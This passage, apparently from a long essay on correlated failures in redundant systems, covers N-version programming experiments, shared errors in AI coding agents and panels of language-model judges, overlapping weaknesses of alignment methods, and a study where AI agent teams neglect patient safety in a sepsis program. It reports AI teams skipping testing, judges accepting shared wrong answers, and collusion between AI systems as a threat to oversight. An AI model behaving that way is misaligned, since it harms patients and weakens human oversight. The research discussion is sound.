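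A shared channel can also deliver a repair as quickly as it delivers a fault. In the 2025 Google outage, engineers began work at 10:53 a.m. Pacific time, found the cause within ten minutes and used a global switch at 11:30 to restore most services, according to the timeline in ilert's *Postmortem Library*. Most regions were stable within two hours. One large region took longer because many programs retrying their failed requests overloaded it.

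Cutting copies off from each other can also make them less safe, because it can prevent the operator from checking them. In Baker and colleagues' example, a pair of disks lasts 6,129 years on average if the operator checks them three times a year, but only 32 years if nobody checks them, because hidden damage builds up on one disk until the other fails. If the connection that makes checking possible also made the second disk fail ten times sooner, the pair would still last 613 years. The connection would do more harm than good only if it made the second failure come more than about 190 times sooner, which could happen if, for instance, an intruder or a faulty command could erase both disks through it.

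A locked vault protects an archive from bad updates, but somebody still has to inspect the copies inside, and Baker and colleagues warn that fetching and handling offline copies is a significant cause of correlated damage. Inspecting the copies over a read-only connection would avoid some of this risk. Someone would still have to write to a damaged copy to repair it, but they could repair one site at a time and check the result before moving on.

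A shared repair channel helps only if the damaged copies can still use it. Google could still switch its failed programs to a safe setting from outside. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair many machines by hand because the fault had left those machines unable to receive the correction. Ariane 5 could not restart its guidance units, because such a unit cannot easily work out which way a rocket is pointing during flight. A civilizational order that relied on automatic repair would therefore need a second channel to each site, and people or machines there able to use it. That channel must not run the software it may have to replace.

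## Programs written independently from one specification

Ariane 5's two guidance units failed together because they ran the same code, so an obvious remedy is to give each unit different code. In N-version programming, which the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and a colleague proposed in the 1970s, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and the system acts on the majority answer. This is a form of design diversity, the practice of building redundant channels differently so that one design fault is less likely to affect them all.

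Supporters of multi-version programming expected separate teams to make different mistakes. If they did, a majority of the versions would almost never be wrong together, and each version could be less reliable than a program running alone would need to be. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a suggestion that buyers could order versions by mail from hobbyists. They also describe systems already in service. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red when they disagreed.

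### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nobody had properly tested whether programs written separately from one specification fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program, part of an imaginary missile defense system, read up to 100 radar points, checked them against fifteen geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a version failed if any result differed from the reference program's. The reference program had already been through several million tests.

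The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each version so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

In a million further tests, six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The versions failed about 700 times on average, and the worst failed 9,656 times. From these counts, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates that if the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such tests, about 100 standard deviations more than expected.

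The assumption of independence was even less accurate for failures shared by more versions. Three or more versions failed together on 704 tests, while the expected number under independence, calculated from the same counts, is less than one. Eight versions failed together on two tests.

The researchers found 45 faults, and by their preliminary count about half involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but cosines hardly change near 0° and 180°, so a program with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them was 0°, but forgot that it could also be 180°. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the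 second did.

In one program, a wrong variable name caused 1,297 failures, but no other program had the same slip in the same place. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch most simple slips like this, while misconceptions shared by many people survive. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different errors could also make programs fail together, because some inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the problem.

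Voting still made failures much less frequent. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote, which is about 17 times lower. The reduction would have been much larger if the versions had failed independently. Independence would have produced an expected 127 coincident failures across the 351 possible pairs of versions, or 0.36 per pair. A triple contains three pairs, so it would have failed about once in a million tests instead of 40 times. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some triples were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

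### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practiced it. In their view, the students who wrote the programs had followed no common development method, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the problem was too small to allow much variety. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

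Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the resulting versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics' best-known study reported only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that its six teams removed before acceptance. But the critics had not measured how often the versions failed together, which is what matters for voting. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, so the designs were nearly the same.

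Joseph objected that a vote returns a wrong answer only if the wrong versions agree, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted any simultaneous failure of a majority. They replied that a system unable to produce an answer has also failed. That depends on the system, since the Gothenburg signals could safely turn red without an answer. The distinction made no difference in this experiment because every result was a yes or a no, so two versions that were wrong about the same result had to agree. A recount that voted on each result separately gave the same figures.

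A second experiment gave the best answer to the critics. A NASA-led group that included Kelly collected 20 programs for a different problem, using a process close to the one the critics recommended, and again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. According to Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, groups of three programs that voted on the output still failed a quarter as often as single programs, on average.

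Bishop gives a better reason for caution about the 1986 figures. Many of the launch conditions count as met if any set of radar points meets them. A program that wrongly rejects one set still gives the right answer if another set qualifies, so its mistake shows only on inputs where no other set does. Suppose a share P₀ of inputs can expose such mistakes, and two versions have unrelated faults that corrupt their internal results with probabilities e₁ and e₂. The versions visibly fail with probabilities P₀e₁ and P₀e₂, and both fail together with probability P₀e₁e₂. This joint failure rate is 1/P₀ times what independence predicts, or a hundred times if P₀ is 1%.

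Bishop concludes that the launch problem may be close to a worst case for this effect. The tenfold excess of joint failures may therefore be unusually large. But the NASA problem left little room for hidden errors of this kind, and its versions still failed together, mainly because the programmers had misunderstood the same things.

Littlewood and colleagues reported in 2001 that the safety-critical systems that used diverse programs had no catastrophic software failures on record, but they thought the evidence was too limited to show how much the diversity had contributed to this record.

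### Why isolated teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even perfectly isolated teams should not be expected to fail independently. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version would fail on input x. This is a measure of how hard the input is. If a manager picks two programmers at random, and neither influences the other, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all the inputs the program will meet, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², and

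average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If one version fails on an unknown input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other version is more likely to have failed too.

Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the remaining 1% causes 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails on one input in a thousand, on average. Two programs both fail on one input in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1²), compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

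The table extends this example to majority votes and compares it with two other cases. In all three, a single version fails on one input in a thousand.

| Versions voting | All inputs equally hard | 1% of inputs defeat 10% of versions | One input in 600 defeats 60% of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.000003 | 0.00028 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.000086 | 0.0011 |
| 9 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.000009 | 0.0012 |

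In the middle case, adding versions still helps, much as a large quantum code can survive a limited burst of errors, but the failure rate falls slowly. In the last case, voting does harm, as it did when a misleading argument swayed most of a panel of judges. However many versions vote, the failure rate cannot fall much below the share of inputs on which more than half of all possible versions would fail.

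Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real programs, so they tried plausible figures. In one example, a single version failed on two of every 10,000 inputs. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

The model matters for any plan that relies on separation. Even if a civilization kept the teams that maintain its archives on different continents, with no contact between them, the teams would still tend to fail on the same hard cases.

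### Using different methods on purpose

If everyone finds the same inputs hard, the teams might do better to work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that a version from each fails on the same input is

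(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance can be negative, so two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that programs produced by each method have a 10% chance of failing on the 1% of inputs that are hardest for that method, and never fail on other inputs. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the two versions fail together once in 10,000 inputs. If the methods share no hard inputs, the versions never fail together. For the rate of joint failure to match independence, only 1% of the inputs that are hard for one method can also be hard for the other.

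Two programs can have faults that never make them fail together. In a follow-up to the Project on Diverse Software experiment, Bishop and colleagues found pairs of faults in which one program could err only by reporting a 1 and the other only by reporting a 0. Since both programs were computing the same value, they could not both be wrong at once. But Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming that a real application would have such faults. A smaller benefit is more likely. If two development methods are equally good on average and their hard inputs differ at all, a pair of programs written with different methods will fail together less often than a pair written with the same method.

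This guarantee covers systems that need only one working version, and it can fail for majority votes. Suppose programs from method A always fail on inputs of types 1 and 2, those from B on types 2 and 3, and those from C on types 1 and 3. A vote among three programs from A fails on two types of input, while a vote among one program from each method fails on all three, because two of the programs are wrong each time. A manager would need to know which inputs each method handles badly, and Littlewood and colleagues note that developers seldom know this.

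### When the specification is at fault

Knight and Leveson believed that none of their shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. Other researchers found that the specification was the main source of shared faults. Bishop reports that most design and coding mistakes were found early, while specification mistakes tended to survive. In one experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, only 12 of the 104 initial faults came from the specification, but it accounted for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

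In the Project on Diverse Software, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the finished versions, every fault they found came from an omission or an ambiguity in the requirements. Five of the faults appeared in only one version, because the teams often resolved these gaps differently. The other two each appeared in two versions.

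Comparing versions is a good way to find faults of the first kind. In a later rerun of the project, it exposed 31 of 33 known faults. Comparison cannot expose a requirement that is clear but wrong, because every team will follow it and all the versions will agree.

Better management of the specification has reduced the number of shared faults. In the most successful experiment Bishop reviews, coordinators sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. No faults from the specification survived acceptance testing, and groups of three versions that decided by vote failed about one-thirteenth as often as single versions. But a mistaken correction sent this way would also reach every team.

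Strict separation makes it harder to find mistakes in the requirements, which programmers can discover by talking to the people who wrote them. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 for this reason, because it would have had to restrict communication between the software engineers and the system engineers.

A locked-in order would face the same choice. Its specification is the founders' values, and separate interpreters can expose an ambiguity in those values by disagreeing. But if the founders made a mistake and stated it clearly, the interpreters will all repeat it, however carefully the order keeps them apart.

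### Coding agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming was rare because it was expensive to have a separate team write each version. AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, have largely removed that obstacle. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. They then ran a million random tests on each of those programs.

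| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387.44 |
| Tests on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115.36 |
| Average failures per voting triple | about 40 | 130.99 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

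The last figure comes from dividing the 115.36 expected coincidences by the 1,128 pairs that forty-eight versions form, then multiplying by three, which gives about 0.3. If the versions had failed independently, triples would have been more than a thousand times as reliable as single versions, but voting made them only three times as reliable. The two experiments used different tests and reference programs, so their failure counts are not strictly comparable, but voting clearly improved reliability less for the agents than for the students.

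In the beta-factor model, a triple that fails a third as often as a single version has a common-cause fraction of about 34%. The fraction is about 6% for the students' triples and 0.83% for pairs of diesel generators at American nuclear plants.

One mistake seems to explain most of the agents' joint failures. It affected two of the launch conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Among the 21 versions that ever failed, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, which is possible only if 16 of the versions all failed on identical inputs. The groups of versions with matching failures included different programming languages and different agent systems.

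The researchers attribute much of the overlap to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. They found an ambiguity about how to measure angles, which matters when two values are almost equal. But the circle mistake looks more like a shared misconception, since the circle through three points is not always the smallest one that contains them.

Ron and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful, and they emphasize that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible triples never failed. Most of those triples owed little to diversity, because 10,296 of them included at least two of the 27 flawless versions and so always had a correct majority. Of the 7,000 triples in which at least two versions had faults, 1,548 passed all one million tests.

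The fall in the average also needs careful reading, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 versions average about 173 failures each, not far above the average of 131 for the voting triples. Voting protected poorly against mistakes that many programs shared, but it protected very well against a single bad program, which is useful because nobody knows in advance which program will be bad.

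### Votes across 224 problems

The launch problem is a single task with a decades-old specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 problems from programming contests. Each model wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, much as the earlier experiments had screened their versions.

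A single solution passed every test 88% of the time. Voting among three solutions raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. To separate the effect of diversity from the quality of the solutions, the researchers divided the actual gain by the gain that independent failures would have produced. The ratio was 0.43 with three solutions and 0.44 with five, so adding two more hardly changed it.

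The source of the versions mattered more than their number. When one model wrote all the versions, voting achieved only 0.27 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.24 with five. Using several programming languages instead of one raised the share from 0.37 to 0.44. Varying the prompt had almost no effect, even though one of the three prompt styles included an instruction to look for unconventional solutions.

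Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same mistake. On one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Comparing the programs by which tests they failed would have overstated their diversity.

The researchers chose problems of medium difficulty and left out the largest models, so the exact shares may not hold for the best current systems. In the study, no combination of models beat the best single one. Working alone, GPT-OSS passed every test 98% of the time, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%.

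## Panels and votes of language models

Language models also make the same mistakes as one another when they answer questions and judge claims. These tasks are closer than programming to the work AI systems would do in a locked-in order, because the lock-in proposal relies on them to vote on how the founders' values apply. The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which assumes that voters err independently.

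### The jury theorem and shared evidence

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, calculated how often a majority is right when people vote between two options, one of them correct. If the voters err independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right only 51% of the time, the majority will be wrong about once in eight billion decisions.

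No democracy is that reliable, and Dietrich and Spiekermann blame the assumption that votes are independent. They imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to communicate so that none can sway another. Most of the advisers will still be wrong together if they all read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, or if they all interpret the figures using the same mistaken theory. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit Krishna Ladha with some of the most systematic earlier work. In three papers from the 1990s, Ladha showed that shared information typically correlates votes even among jurors who never influence each other, and proved jury theorems that need much less independence.

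Votes become independent again if one considers only cases with the same common causes, such as those in which the published figures mislead. But in those cases each voter is probably wrong, so Condorcet's assumption of competence fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assume only that circumstances favor the truth to any given degree at least as often as they mislead to that degree. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption, but their reliability approaches a limit below certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the limit as the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side. The panel of 101 judges faced such a limit, set by the share of cases in which an argument misled most of them.

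These theorems also assume that all voters are equally competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding members who are less competent than the existing ones can make a group do worse.

### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated errors into a number of votes. Let ρ be the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Averaging n votes reduces their random variation to (1 + (n−1)ρ)/n of a single vote's, compared with 1/n if the votes are independent. The group therefore carries as much information as

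n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent voters, which is its effective number of votes. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine language models from seven model families. Their errors on one test had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five of the judges were already worth 1.96 votes on average, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

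The panel judged 1,000 items from each of three reasoning tests. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained a situation. A hundred people had answered each item, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
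| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Panel's shortfall from independent voting, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of those. They shared at least one bias, a tendency to see contradictions that most people did not. Established methods for giving more weight to the better judges closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

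People often disagree about such items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable alternative readings that the models share. Kohli measured the items' difficulty by how much people disagreed and found that it explained only 7% of the MNLI shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure. But an item that people find easy may still be hard for every model. Human annotators were worth more by the same formula, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, although the comparison favors them because their majority defined the correct answer.

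### Shared training as a cause

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines hundreds of models' answers on two public leaderboards to find the sources of correlation between them. When two models both missed a question on the Helm leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement above chance is to be expected, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but the differences between pairs of models are informative. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

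A model's name does not always show what it has in common with other models. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. Some of this is probably unavoidable, because as models improve they make fewer slips, and a larger share of their errors comes from questions that are tricky, ambiguous or wrongly marked. Correlated mistakes also matter when a model only checks others' work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

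These comparisons cannot separate the effect of training from everything else that related models share. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) came closer by comparing one model before and after a particular stage of training. In its market, copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and the price combined their opinions. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions and were not about future events.

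Ten copies of a language model had an error correlation of 0.70, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. This equivalent number barely changed between five copies and forty. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy alone.

Begin and colleagues isolated the preference training stage, which adjusts a model towards the kinds of answers that raters prefer. In Tulu 3, an openly released family of models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. By the formula, ten copies of the larger model were worth 1.9 votes before preference training and 1.3 after it, although each copy's accuracy rose from 68% to 78%.

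These results are good evidence that shared training causes shared errors, though each trial had only 50 questions, and questions about misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation. Preference training is only part of the cause, since a version of Llama with no training beyond pretraining still had a correlation of 0.36 between copies.

### Questions that every model misses

If every model in a group gets a question wrong, a vote or any other method of choosing among their answers will get it wrong too. The group's accuracy therefore cannot exceed one minus the all-fail rate, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

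Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. They did so on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. This is an all-fail rate of 0.052, so no vote among the models could have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. Chen also fitted a standard statistical model to how often each pair of models failed together. It predicted an all-fail rate of about 0.023, less than half the observed rate.

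Groups of models with the same pairwise correlations between errors can differ greatly in how often all their models fail together. Suppose two groups of three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. In both groups, every model is wrong on 20 questions and every pair is wrong together on 8. The correlation is then 0.25 for every pair, and each group is worth two effective votes.

| Number of questions on which | Group A | Group B |
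|---|---|---|
| all three models are right | 64 | 56 |
| exactly one is wrong | 12 | 36 |
| exactly two are wrong | 24 | 0 |
| all three are wrong | 0 | 8 |
| the majority is wrong | 24 | 8 |

At least one model in group A answers each question correctly, so someone who always knew which model to trust could get all 100 questions right. With group B, that person could get at most 92. But majority voting does worse with group A, where it fails on 24 questions, more than any single model does, than with group B, where it fails on 8. A low correlation, a high effective number of votes or a low all-fail rate therefore does not guarantee a reliable vote. Similarly, all nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong on 5% of the MNLI items, but the majority was wrong on 28%.

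Chen attributes the excess of total failures to a small share of questions that every model gets wrong, which sets a floor on the all-fail rate, much as in the beta-factor model. A statistical model based on pairs of language models instead predicts that the rate will keep falling towards zero as more are added. Consistent with Chen's explanation, the paper found that this prediction was accurate for two models and became steadily worse for larger groups.

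The MATH-500 estimate is based on only 17 cases in which every model failed, so the 95% confidence interval for the all-fail rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model scored 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for a benchmark that Chen elsewhere counts among those that models have nearly mastered. Strict marking or faulty answer keys may therefore account for some of the 17 failures. If five were marking errors, the rate would drop to 3.6%, which is still above the prediction, but the prediction would probably drop too.

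Other tests make it less likely that marking explains all the shared failures. Eighteen models all failed the same 5 of 63 hard programming problems, which were marked by running the code. When models had to write their own answers to 79 graduate-level science questions, they all got the same ten wrong, but when they could choose from a list, at least one model got each question right. With a list, at least one model in a large group will probably guess correctly. That raises the highest score a perfect chooser among the models' answers could reach, but it does little for a majority vote, because the other models easily outvote a lucky guesser.

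### Whether mixing models helps

The obvious remedy is to combine models from different families. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this on pairs drawn from 15 models, measuring how often both models accepted the same false claim. They mostly used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity, because these were more accurate than the model's written answers.

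With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The reason is that two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept a given one with probability

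p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Diversity reduces only the second term. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 then reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate from 20% to 17.3% would have about the same effect. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, some of the models that appeared only in mixed pairs were less accurate than average, which hid part of the benefit of mixing. Removing those models still left a gain of at most one percentage point, which was not statistically clear among models of similar size.

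This result is discouraging for a checker that works alone, but coincidence matters much less in a large panel, so lower correlation should be worth more there. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved a result that shows how much more. They assume that each model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that every pair of scores has correlation r. If each model has error rate e, the error of an infinitely large group, even with the best possible way of combining answers, is

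Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the floor is about 12% if r is 0.5 and under 5% if r is 0.25. Halving the correlation therefore reduces the floor by more than half. Chen's results suggest that the true floor may be higher, since models of this kind underestimated how often everyone fails.

Several experiments have found that diverse groups of models do better. Turkmen and colleagues chose models for the new information each added to the group, and on three datasets these groups did better than groups of the most accurate models. Chen compared three different models of similar quality with three answers from the single best model. The mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which was not statistically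 significant.

The models had to be of similar quality for voting to help. Chen tried all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models of mixed quality. On average, a trio's majority vote was 10 points less accurate than its best member on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on easier tests. The jury theorem literature describes this danger of adding less competent voters.

Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, which raised their effective number from 1.57 to 2.05 without reducing accuracy. Mixing two model families raised it to about 2.2. Making the copies answer more randomly raised it to 3.4, but each copy's accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%, so the extra independence came from noise. Diversity therefore has a modest effect on current models, much as it had on AI-written programs.

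### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

AI developers also build redundancy by applying several safety methods to one system, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the benefit depends on how much the methods' weaknesses overlap.

Dung and Mai assessed seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods fit easily into current training. In one, humans rate a model's answers; in another, an AI rates them according to written principles; and in the third, a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Dung and Mai judged the method based on human ratings vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. Using all three would therefore provide much less protection than using three methods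 with different weaknesses.

A better combination pairs debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, with representation engineering, which detects and alters concepts inside a model. According to the paper's table, only dangerous generalization, in which a system behaves well in training but differently in new situations, clearly threatens both. This is the condition closest to value drift, and it threatens six of the seven methods. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals, which would probably be less capable than its competitors.

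These expert judgments are not based on failure rates, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. Their table and text disagree about whether one method, iterated amplification, can resist deception. The analysis is most useful as a list of shared weaknesses to test for.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents in a team may take less responsibility because others are present, as Sagan feared guards would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine running the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between patient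 safety and lower cost.

In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but 1 and 5 points for two less capable ones. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

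Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors. This fits diffusion of responsibility, but it does not prove that the behaviors caused the whole gap. The behaviors also explained less of the gap in the news task.

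The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of them, with permission to change any part of the program. This usually brought the team back to about the level of a single agent. Teams still did worse when reviewers had to approve each piece of work, even if the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help.

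The eight coders each had a separate part of the job, so they were not backups for one another. A panel could avoid this by having every member judge the whole case, but an institution that runs a civilization would have to divide its work somewhere. Putting one agent in charge of safety also makes the result depend on that agent, and a central interpreter of the founding values would create the same dependence.

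### From shared errors to shared drift

These experiments show that separate AI systems often fail together without communicating. Nearly all of them tested facts, reasoning or code, while the sepsis task tested a choice between conflicting goals at one moment. None measured value drift, so they don't show whether the systems' values would also drift together over centuries. The correlation in value drift could be higher or lower than the correlation in factual errors.

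A vote on values can have a correct answer in the sense that the jury theorem requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the answer can be set by a standard fixed before the group votes, and need not be a moral truth independent of people. For a locked-in order, that standard could be what the founders would have decided. But the founders might have left no answer for a new dilemma, and even if they had one in mind, nobody could look it up afterwards to check the panel's accuracy.

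Gorbett and colleagues examined how much shared error one can detect without an answer key. They showed models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the written answers that two models agreed on were wrong, but contradictions alone could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%. In the remaining errors, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so they did not contradict themselves. An order could use similar paired questions to catch judges who contradict themselves, but judges who had all drifted to the same coherent position would pass.

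A defender of the lock-in proposal can point out that developers don't design today's models to be independent. They aim for accuracy and answers that people like, and they train on much of the same text. An institution that wanted independent judges could train each one differently, and Begin and colleagues have shown that training can change the correlation greatly. However, the judges would all have to apply the founders' values, and the proposal would start them from copies of the same minds. In the closest existing experiment, giving ten copies of a model different roles made them worth about two independent votes.

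The defender's better argument is that future judges may rarely be wrong. Kohli's judges were each wrong on about a third of the MNLI items, but if future judges were wrong once in a billion cases, a panel worth only two independent votes might be reliable enough.

An order that made one irreversible ruling a year for a million years could tolerate about one failure in 100 million rulings, the same limit as for the five-site archive. A test of 330 questions could not confirm a rate that low. Even if Chen's 67 models had never all failed the same question, the result would have shown only that the all-fail rate was probably below about 1%. An order that could reverse its rulings could tolerate more errors, provided that enough of its judges recognized the mistake.

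## Separate settlements as insurance against extinction

A civilization spread over many settlements can lose most of them and recover, provided the survivors resettle the rest, whereas a panel of judges fails when most of its members are wrong. Advocates of space settlement often give this as a reason to leave Earth. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a paper on searching for alien civilizations, makes the case confidently. It accepts that a fixed yearly risk of extinction must eventually end any civilization, but argues that this reasoning applies only while the civilization can destroy itself and all its colonies. According to the paper, spreading to a nearby star removes the danger from interplanetary war and from the home star, and spreading across much of the Galaxy also removes the danger from exploding stars.

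### Butterflies that outlast their colonies

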